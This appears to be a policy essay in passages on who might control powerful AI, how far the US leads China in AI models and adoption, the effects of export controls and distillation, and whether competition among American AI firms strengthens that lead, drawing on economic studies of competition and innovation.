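Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, says partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide what values frontier models have and when anyone may use them. *The battle for AI sovereignty*, from the European free-market foundation ECAEF, compares Western governments with China's, which places Communist Party committees inside large firms and directs research by decree. Western companies can go to court, and parliaments can change the law, but ECAEF thinks governments that invoke national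 security reach much the same result through procurement and security designations. Fried thinks this comparison is overstated because the legal foundations and aims differ. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation, and the courts have so far given conflicting rulings.

Control by one government looks like a nearer danger than control by one company. A government already has police, soldiers, courts and taxes, and it could take control of the leading models without any breakthrough in AI research. A company has none of these, so it would first have to build AI powerful enough to make up for their absence. However, voters can remove an elected government but not a chief executive. Independent companies and courts can each make it harder for a government to misuse AI, which is a reason not to address private power by moving all of it to the state.

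### Altman's warnings

In the summer of 2026, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that it would be "very, very bad" if a single company or government controlled AI, according to News Anyway. In an August interview, he said that fear of AI escaping human control could itself lead to concentrated control, because frightened people may give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, interprets the August remark as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who wants stronger government regulation.

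In a series of posts in September, Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) presents these as his two greatest fears. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he welcomed a federal safety framework.

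An obvious objection to Altman's warning is that he runs one of the few companies it covers. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, so outsiders can't inspect how they are built, as News Anyway points out. It also gains commercially if the public sees a more cautious rival as a threat to liberty. In its defence, OpenAI released two smaller open-weight models in 2025 and, unlike Anthropic, signed a 2026 industry letter asking policymakers not to restrict open weights. Altman's motives also don't make his argument wrong, and Cotra, who proposes rules that would bind OpenAI, shares his concern about a single dominant company.

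His remedy is the weaker part of his argument. He wants to put AI "in the hands of people" and to have companies compete. According to Clubic's *Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir*, he considers this much better for the world than one dominant entity. Competition does limit what each company can do, but ChatGPT subscribers use the model on terms that OpenAI sets and can change. Hundreds of millions of people could use such a model every day without gaining any control over it.

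## How far ahead of China is the United States, and in what?

Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models between three and nine months behind the best American ones. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so every month counts. A two-year lead would leave much more room for caution. These figures cover only what the best models can do, and the country with the best models can still be behind in putting AI to use.

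### How researchers measure the lead

Researchers estimate the American lead by taking a recent Chinese model and finding how much earlier an American model first scored as high. That gap equals the current lead only if Chinese models take the same time to match today's best American ones, and nobody can know how long that will take until it happens.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

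For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, seven and a half months earlier. But Epoch's uncertainty range for the DeepSeek model runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The lag would be under five months if the true score were at the top of that range, and at least ten months if it were at the bottom. So the average lag over several years is more reliable than any single comparison.

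Epoch counts from the day the public could use a model, which probably understates the American lead. Epoch's table lists o3 as first published in December 2024, four months before its release, and counting from then would make DeepSeek's lag more than eleven months. A writer at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to Epoch's average as a personal estimate, because OpenAI and Anthropic often wait months to release their strongest models, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The extra months matter little to a customer choosing a model, but they matter a lot to anyone worried about what a developer could do with an unreleased one.

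Other estimates are similar or a little lower. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* put the gap at three to six months.

The nine-month figure that Tom's Hardware published in late November is a projection. It assumes that American efforts to stop distillation will slow Chinese developers further. The same article cites a measurement by Epoch, which found a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By the time the article appeared, each country had a better model.

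Gaps in test scores can give a very different impression. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But the size of the gap depends on the test. Two models that answer nearly every question correctly will have close scores, even if one reached that level a year after the other. On the harder Intelligence Index of November 2026, the two countries' best models were 18 points apart.

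### What compute and distillation contribute

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to explain the size of the gap. According to ChinaTalk's summary of its work, the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch measures.

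Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so the American advantage amounts to four doublings. If every doubling is worth the same, each adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, and the estimate becomes:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio) − months recovered by distillation

80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips because the 6.5 months it recovers equal two doublings.

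The estimate's weakness is its assumption that each doubling of compute is always worth a lead of 3.25 months. That is true only if the leader's effective compute, which combines more chips with better methods, doubles every 3.25 months, or grows about thirteenfold a year. A developer with half the leader's compute would then be where the leader was 3.25 months ago. If effective compute doubled only every 6.5 months, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 26 months instead of 13. If the next big gains came from an idea that spreads easily and needs few chips, the advantage would be worth less than 13 months.

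The estimates also fit together less well if we include ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models. The lead is then nine months, and adding 6.5 months for distillation brings it to 15.5, which is 2.5 months more than compute alone should produce. American developers may have other advantages, such as money and talent, or distillation may help Chinese developers less than IFP thinks.

The evidence on distillation is thin. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. But that teacher was far stronger than its student, whereas the best Chinese models are already fairly close to the American ones they learn from. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which roughly agrees with IFP. Beren (2026),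 in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that the outputs of frontier models are a very good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also concludes that distillation cannot fully explain that progress.

China's own inventions in efficiency are another possible explanation, but they narrow the gap only if they help Chinese developers more than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if both sides benefit equally from a technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Distillation helps followers more, because the leader has no stronger model to copy, but it cannot take a follower past the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly gave this limit as a reason for banning his AI division from distilling other companies'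 models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

### What the race is about

A seven-month lead in the best models is weak evidence of a lead in using them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) divides the contest into model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience, meaning the ability to stay politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely. It also dislikes the word "race", because the contest has no finishing line after which one side has won for good.

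Military strength depends on what the armed forces actually use. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, for use in cyberattacks and in coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that researchers linked to the military and the defence industry do much of the published Chinese work on how to distil models undetected. This evidence doesn't show how well such systems would work in a war. American forces have better models to choose from, but the president's order to drop Claude showed that the military doesn't automatically benefit from a company's lead.

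China has a stronger claim to lead in adopting AI across the economy. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described "AI Plus", a national programme to bring AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains how adoption could lead to more adoption. Factories that use AI produce data about their machines and processes, which developers can use to build better industrial AI, which more factories then adopt. Limits on training chips might not stop this, because cheap open-weight models need relatively little compute to run. China also installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web. The programme and the robots show that conditions favour adoption, but they don't prove that Chinese companies have gained much from AI so far.

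The United States is well ahead of China in AI revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. But revenue understates how widely people use Chinese models, because many are free to download.

These contests call for different policies. A lead of a few months at the frontier matters if a new model could break into power grids. For manufacturing, it matters more whether a factory in Ohio uses AI at all, and delaying the newest model for safety tests would have little effect on that.

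### Talent, electricity and data

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, a centre for AI policy research, examines six beliefs that people use to argue that America must not slow down. Three are about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about what comes out of it (sales, the use of open-weight models and adoption). She thinks people often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and that fear of losing makes them believe selective evidence. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, nobody had a clear answer. If those who say America must get further ahead before it can be cautious don't name a number, no lead will ever meet their condition.

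Several well-known AI researchers have returned to China, including the chief executive of Moonshot AI. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian adds that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and offer researchers less compute for experiments. These figures only cover researchers who had already come to the United States, however, and The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent there has dropped 89% since 2017. The number of new arrivals hardly matters over the next year or two, but it could matter a great deal over ten years.

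China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian also notes that China has less electricity per person, which isn't very relevant because data centres need spare power in particular places, and a national average doesn't measure that. Her better argument is that electricity is useless for AI without chips. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but they can't get enough advanced ones. The United States has plenty of chips but long waits to connect new power plants, so China's advantage in electricity could become important if its chip shortage ended.

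Qian argues that China's extensive surveillance gives it little advantage in training data. Raw data matters mainly in the first stage of training, she says, when developers everywhere use much the same text from the web, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Developers now put more of their effort into the later stages. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these stages used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and projects 55% by late 2026. Chinese developers still buy some of the specialised data for these stages from abroad. Qian's argument is convincing for frontier models but weaker for industrial AI, where records from Chinese factories are the specialised data a developer would want.

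### Have export controls worked?

The United States and the Netherlands have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines since 2019. Washington added broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and on fast memory in December 2024. China still makes chips, but fewer and worse ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. According to Anthropic, an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027.

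Chinese companies can still build good models under export controls because the controls affect the whole AI ecosystem more than any single training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains. A company can usually gather enough chips to train one good model, but it is much harder to find enough to also run hundreds of experiments and serve millions of customers. RAND also criticizes officials for repeatedly acting months late and letting useful chips through.

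China also gets many American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. Smugglers bring in other chips, and American prosecutors charged three people in one case with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The largest channel is renting, because the rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so they could train a model on about 300 rented servers.

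Critics of the controls argue that they pushed China into building its own industry. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, cite earlier research that found this effect in Chinese technology generally. They also counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save compute.

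The difference amounts to about one extra copy per project every eight weeks. This is a correlation, and other events in the same weeks may explain it. China was also promoting open-source software and its own chips before the controls began. When Washington approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, in January 2026, Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. So Beijing seems to want independence whether or not America sells it chips. This weakens the argument made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would profit from the sales, that selling chips would keep Chinese developers on American technology.

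Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* objects instead that the controls focus on hardware when AI progress no longer depends on it so heavily. Distillation and efficient models partly support this. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) found that Chinese chips were catching up on several measures, though serious bottlenecks remained.

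The controls may well have both slowed China and strengthened its wish for independence. So far the slowdown looks like the larger effect, because China's own chip output is still tiny compared with America's. This could change if Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips and memory in large numbers.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's paper goes further and claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has cracked down on smuggling, closed the rental loophole, tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and obstructed distillation. China has nothing comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Washington has more influence in safety talks with Beijing. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.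 China adopts AI faster than America does, and sells cheap, good-enough systems to poorer countries.

IFP's formula gives a rough check on the claim. If American chips supply two-thirds of China's compute, losing all of them would cut it to a third and raise the American advantage from 16 to 48 times. An advantage of 48 times is about 5.6 doublings, or a lead of 18 months if distillation also stopped completely. So a lead of 12 months seems plausible if both policies mostly work, and 18 is about the most that compute alone could deliver. A lead of 24 months would need an advantage of around 170 times. A study that Anthropic cites projects only about 11 times under stricter controls, or 11 months by the formula.

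Anthropic could answer that the formula leaves out AI speeding up research, which would favour whoever has the most compute for experiments. If that happens quickly, estimates of the lead based on past experience will be too low. But nobody has shown such a speed-up at anything like the necessary scale. Two scenarios also cannot cover every possibility. For instance, the United States might close the loopholes while China's own chip industry does better than expected.

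Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since its proposals would hamper its Chinese competitors. But Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's new defences against distillation may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. Anthropic says these defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but doubts that this will last.

Parts of the first scenario began to happen in late 2026. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that, besides the stricter rental rules, Washington announced on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare computing power. This spare capacity and Zhipu's reported delays both suggest that the rental rules are keeping Chinese customers away. An earlier measure also had a clear effect. After Malaysia began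 to require export permits for AI chips under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

It is too early to see how the new rules have affected the US lead. Developers need months to train and test a model, so the Chinese models of November 2026 relied heavily on chips that their developers could still rent earlier in the year. If the rules work, the gap should widen with China's 2027 models.

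## Why would competition between American firms help against China?

Export controls protect the American lead by slowing down Chinese developers. Supporters of competition want to protect it by speeding up the American ones. They rarely set out their argument in full, but their writings contain four premises and a conclusion:

1. Leadership in AI matters for American security and prosperity.
2. Rivalry makes firms improve their models faster.
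3. A country with several developers is more resilient than a country with one.
4. Low prices and a wide choice of products spread American technology abroad.
5. The government should therefore protect rivalry and avoid restraints.

### Where the premises come from

The first premise is official policy. The White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, was one of three officials who signed the introduction. But the country with the largest ecosystem may not have the best model. Sacks usually measures the lead by how many months ahead the best models are. In *America's AI strategy must be built to win* (2026), Joe Guy, a former Homeland Security official, argues that the contest is about whose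 technology the world uses. So people who agree that the United States must lead may want quite different policies.

Sacks made the case for the second premise in an August 2025 post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He wrote that five major American companies were competing at the frontier and that this "brings out the best in everyone". His evidence was that the leading models had similar scores and that the companies kept overtaking one another. He also thought that having several strong companies would make it harder for business and government to jointly control what people may say. He acknowledged that the market might consolidate once the investment boom ended.

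In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, similarly credited competitive pressure with much of AI's rapid progress. The competition the two men describe is real, but they can't know how fast a single company would have moved without rivals.

The most careful source for the third premise is Corrigan's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. He cites a July 2024 failure involving security software from one company, CrowdStrike, which disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies. He also thinks comfortable incumbents miss new ideas, as when American carmakers were slow to respond to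 small Japanese cars in the 1970s and when DeepSeek's cheaper methods caught American AI developers off guard.

Having several suppliers helps only if they don't all fail at the same time. If each of three models has a one in 20 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in 8,000. If the developers all use the same method and it causes the flaw, the chance is still one in 20. Corrigan himself lists six rich American companies that spent years building ever-larger language models, so the number of developers is a poor measure of resilience. But having several suppliers does protect a customer in a dispute with one of them. When federal agencies had to drop Claude in 2026, they could turn to other American models.

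The fourth premise is about customers abroad. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* that most businesses don't need the best model. He expects a model with 80% of the capability at 20% of the cost to sell far better, and fears that cheap Chinese models will become the default around the world. He thinks relying on closed frontier models and strict safety rules would mean outsourcing the race to Anthropic. Guy adds that companies starting with Chinese models will be slow to switch. Leamer gives no source for his percentages, but the general point is plausible.

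The White House proposed a different way to win foreign customers, in which groups of American companies would offer other countries complete packages of chips, models and applications. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that the government would give selected packages priority and help finance them with loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance. CNAS (2025) describes this as a move away from relying mainly on export restrictions. The programme might work well, but because officials would choose which companies to support, it is closer to industrial policy than to open competition.

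### From rivalry to fewer restraints

Sacks has repeatedly used this conclusion to oppose proposals. In January 2026, he worried that 1,200 different state AI laws could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026). In June, he objected to an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

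In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an earlier version of its K3.1 Pro. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Sacks responded that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and demands that federal agencies approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He said America had won the internet through "permissionless innovation" and wanted the government to deal with risks in a targeted way.

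Kimi K3 is weak evidence against regulation. The US government began interfering with American releases only in June, so Moonshot must have done most of its catching up while American developers had the freedom that Sacks wants to preserve. His internet example is also incomplete, because the internet grew out of public funding. But Sacks is warning about the future, and a rule that only American developers have to follow could slow them down.

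The conclusion also requires a premise that isn't on the list. A rule can slow down every American developer without making them compete any less. If each had to wait four weeks for a safety test before releasing a model, they would still want to beat one another, but the American lead over China in released models would shrink by about four weeks. Someone who opposes the test has to argue that those four weeks are worth more than whatever the test would prevent, because the benefits of competition don't settle that question.

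### Three policies with the same slogan

People who call for more competition between American firms to help against China may want any of three policies. One is to protect the rivalry among the leading developers, which Sacks praised in 2025. The government would mainly have to block mergers between them and avoid favouring one.

Competition can also come from smaller firms entering the market, though this may need more active government. According to Corrigan, large companies can use computing power, data, access to models, and distribution channels such as app stores to shut out rivals. He suggests responses ranging from antitrust enforcement to government purchasing. The White House also wants to make computing power easier for start-ups to get. Buyers often have to sign long contracts with the big cloud companies, so it proposed spot and forward markets, like those for commodities, where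 smaller buyers could get computing power without a long contract.

The third policy is freedom from government release controls. Sacks defended it after the June 2026 delays, warning that abandoning its pro-innovation strategy would endanger the United States.

The first two policies conflict when a leading developer, or the cloud company behind it, keeps smaller firms out. Corrigan would consider using antitrust law in such cases. The White House, by contrast, ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and past settlements, to challenge any that unduly burden AI innovation. Corrigan accepts that the large companies are valuable to the United States and that American leadership would almost certainly weaken if they lost their dominance. But he argues that protecting them from competition would make them complacent, and that even if they were broken up, much of their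 capacity would remain in the American economy.

Guy and Sacks both dislike gatekeepers. Guy wants start-ups to be able to build products without a large AI company's permission, whereas Sacks worries about requiring permission from a federal agency. Even if the government abolished all its release controls, Anthropic could still decide who may use Mythos.

Release controls can hurt or help smaller firms. A $5 million test would be trivial for Google but could ruin a start-up. This supports Vice President Vance's claim, which the White House quoted in its plan, that onerous regulation unfairly benefits incumbents. But if the test applied only to the most capable models, it would burden the leaders and give smaller firms time to catch up. So someone who mainly wants new firms to enter the market might support a control that Sacks would oppose.

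The Action Plan includes more government involvement than the slogan suggests. It calls for stricter export controls and for federal agencies to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Some businesspeople also object more to unpredictable decisions than to rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that it is hard to build when the rules keep changing.

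### Would a monopolist innovate less?

Economists have argued about the second premise since the 1940s. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces the debate to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought competition could discourage innovation. A company has to pay for research before it can profit from the result. If rivals copy the result immediately, prices fall to cost and the company never recovers its spending. A company with market power keeps more of the reward and already has profits to fund research.

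Kenneth Arrow challenged this in 1962 by asking how much each kind of company would gain from an invention. If an invention would earn its owner $10 billion a year, a monopolist that already makes $7 billion would gain only $3 billion, because the new product would replace its old one. A company that makes no profit in a competitive market would gain the full $10 billion. If the research costs the equivalent of $5 billion a year, only the second company has a reason to do it. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

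The threat of a new competitor can give a monopolist a stronger reason to innovate, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982. Suppose that a newcomer will make the invention if the monopolist doesn't, and that they would then share the market, with the old monopolist earning $3 billion and the newcomer $5 billion. The monopolist would earn $10 billion by making the invention itself, which makes the invention worth $7 billion to it, compared with $5 billion to the newcomer. So even a monopolist may work hard on new products if somebody else could plausibly make them first.

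OpenAI's early history illustrates both Arrow's argument and Schumpeter's. Having little existing business to protect helped the start-up set off the AI boom with ChatGPT in November 2022, even though much richer companies had worked on AI for years. But answering users' questions was so expensive that OpenAI needed a dominant company's money to continue. In January 2023, Corrigan writes, it accepted $10 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft, which became its exclusive cloud provider.

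### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found that both effects matter, at different levels of competition. They studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, using data from 1973 to 1994. To measure innovation, they counted the companies' patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. To measure competition, they subtracted each industry's average profit margin, after allowing for the cost of capital, from 1. An industry with a 10% margin scores 0.9, and one with perfect competition scores 1.

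Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, so the graph looks like an upside-down U. If *c* is the competition score, their preferred equation is:

log of expected patents = 387.46*c* − 204.55*c*² + industry and year effects

This reaches its peak at *c* = 387.46 ÷ (2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which means a profit margin of roughly 5%. According to the equation, an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44% fewer. The median score in the data was 0.95, so about half the observations were on each side of the peak.

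A successful invention can itself reduce competition, so a simple correlation between competition and innovation could mislead. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition that came from government policy: privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and action by the British competition authority. These policies had little obvious connection with how innovative an industry was. The curve stayed almost the same. It also had the same shape when they used research spending instead of patents, but far fewer companies reported research spending, and the result was not statistically significant.

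One explanation is that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the companies are to one another. When rivals are level, competition keeps their profits low, and a company can earn more by innovating to get ahead. A company that is far behind can expect only modest profits even if it catches up, and tougher competition reduces those profits further. Competition can therefore encourage the leading companies to innovate while discouraging the rest.

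This supports the second premise for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were nearly level in November 2026. It is less encouraging for Meta, SpaceXAI or a start-up, because the harder the top three compete, the less a follower gains by catching up with them. Aghion and colleagues also found that the technological gap between leaders and followers grows with competition. So the first of the three policies may work against the second even if no leading company acts unfairly.

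The study's measures can't show where AI is on the curve. A company that loses money scores above 1, beyond perfect competition, even if its losses come from heavy investment rather than from rivals forcing its prices down. AI developers also keep many of their methods secret, so much of their progress would not appear in patents. The general evidence on competition is mixed, according to Griffith and Van Reenen. Their earlier work with Richard Blundell found that British industries produced more innovations after they became more competitive, but that companies with larger market shares innovated more than others in the same industry. A few large companies in close competition would fit both findings.

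### The Bell Labs decree

Economists often look to the Bell System, which dominated American telecommunications, for evidence about smaller firms. Researchers at its Bell Labs invented the transistor and the solar cell. The US government sued to break up the company in 1949. A 1956 consent decree, or court-approved settlement, left Bell intact but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries.

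In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents. They used closely matched patents from other companies for comparison (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020, the published version). Over the first five years, citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. New patents also increased by 25% in the affected fields compared with similar ones.

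The exact size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at only 7%. But both versions found that the benefits came where Bell did not do business. The decree achieved very little in telecommunications, because Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anybody else, so companies using the free patents couldn't reach customers.

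Bell's history supports both Schumpeter and Arrow. Monopoly profits helped pay for research that a company under more pressure might have cut. But Corrigan says Bell also held back inventions that threatened its existing business, including the answering machine.

The study supports intervention on behalf of smaller firms, but it offers almost no evidence about rivalry among leading firms. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that the government helps innovation mainly by staying out of the way. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the case against Bell one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

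A similar decree would probably do less at the AI frontier. A start-up that received all of OpenAI's training methods for free would still need thousands of chips to use them. The decree would help more if the start-up were adapting a smaller model for, say, hospitals, which takes far less compute. Even then, the large companies might control the cloud service or app store it relied on, as Bell controlled the telephone network. Compulsory sharing could also discourage future research. The study doesn't measure this risk for Bell, because the free licences covered only patents that already existed.

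Forcing a company to share its technology can also help foreign rivals, which matters more in a race with China than in an ordinary antitrust case. Watzinger and colleagues quote two economists who thought Bell's licensing policy had created enormous wealth abroad as well as in the United States. If Washington made an American AI developer publish its methods, Chinese developers could read them too.

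### What it costs to divide the chips

High fixed costs also mean that competition can reduce the number of competitors. As customers come to see models as interchangeable, developers have to cut prices, and fewer can earn back the cost of training. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz described this effect in 1980. So a price war might spread American AI abroad (the fourth premise) while leaving fewer American developers to provide resilience (the third).

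Rivals also divide the country's chips among themselves. If three companies each own a third, each can use only that third to train its best model. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of compute puts a company about 3.25 months ahead. A single company with all the chips would be about five months (3.25 × log₂ 3) ahead of the three. With five equal companies, the difference would be about seven and a half months. Competition lengthens the American lead only if it speeds up research by more than this difference.

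This calculation probably exaggerates the delay caused by rivalry. It assumes that a monopolist would buy as many chips as three rivals and use them as well, which Arrow's argument gives us reason to doubt. Investors have paid for many of these chips because each company was trying to beat the others. Three laboratories can also try three different ideas and copy whichever works. Nobody has measured these benefits in months, so it is hard to say whether they outweigh the delay, but the delay is too large to ignore when the lead is only six to nine months.

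### China's crowded field

China provides a rough test because it also has many competing developers. Ron Wright, an industry representative, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that Chinese organisations had released more than 1,500 large language models by 2025, about 40% of the world's total. Most were far from the frontier, but Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all produced strong models. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost about 40% less.

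Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American ones with far less compute, which fits the idea that rivalry speeds up progress. But distillation has helped them too. Corrigan attributes DeepSeek's efficient methods to American controls that forced it to economise, and notes that Chinese companies get close support from the state. We therefore can't tell from the Chinese record how much of this progress is due to rivalry.

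Having so many developers may even hold China back. If five equal Chinese companies combined their chips, the formula would put them about seven and a half months further ahead, enough to close the average gap that Epoch AI measures. This estimate is surely too optimistic, for the same reasons as in the American case, but it suggests that Beijing might gain something by merging its developers. China also has plenty of rivalry, so it is hard to credit the American lead to rivalry, and the difference in chips explains that lead much better.

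## What speaks against relying on competition?

Competition splits a country's chips among rivals, who repeat some of each other's work because they keep it secret. Suppose four American developers each own a quarter of the chips. If they pooled them, they could put four times as much compute into one model as any of them could alone. That is two doublings, worth about 6.5 months by the Institute for Progress's estimate, which is nearly as long as the average American lead since 2023. They would also need to run each experiment only once, whereas four separate companies may all run the same failed experiment.

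This gain comes only once, but a merger's drawbacks may recur every year. A single project would have no American rivals and would probably answer to more committees. If that made its progress 20% slower, it would fall back by 2.4 months a year and lose the whole gain in under three years. If progress were 40% slower, the gain would last about 16 months. Combining four companies' staff and software also takes time, and three months without research would erase almost half the gain before the project had trained anything.

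With a single project, the country would probably lose some parallel experiments too. Suppose there are four promising ways to improve models, and each has a 30% chance of working within a year. If four companies each try a different one, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds, and the others can try to copy it. A single project would have enough chips to try all four, but its managers would have to keep funding three methods they believed in less than their favourite. The companies lose this advantage if they all pursue the same approach.

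Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that bureaucracy and lost innovation might make a single project slower, even if it had all the chips. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) China might also respond by merging its own developers. If it merged four equal ones, it would gain the same 6.5 months, and the American lead would not grow. Forethought adds that China might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

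### National and allied projects

The most detailed plan for pooling comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for a very large cluster and train frontier models on it. They would begin with a pilot and, if it worked, build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, partly by giving their partnership first claim on the best chips.

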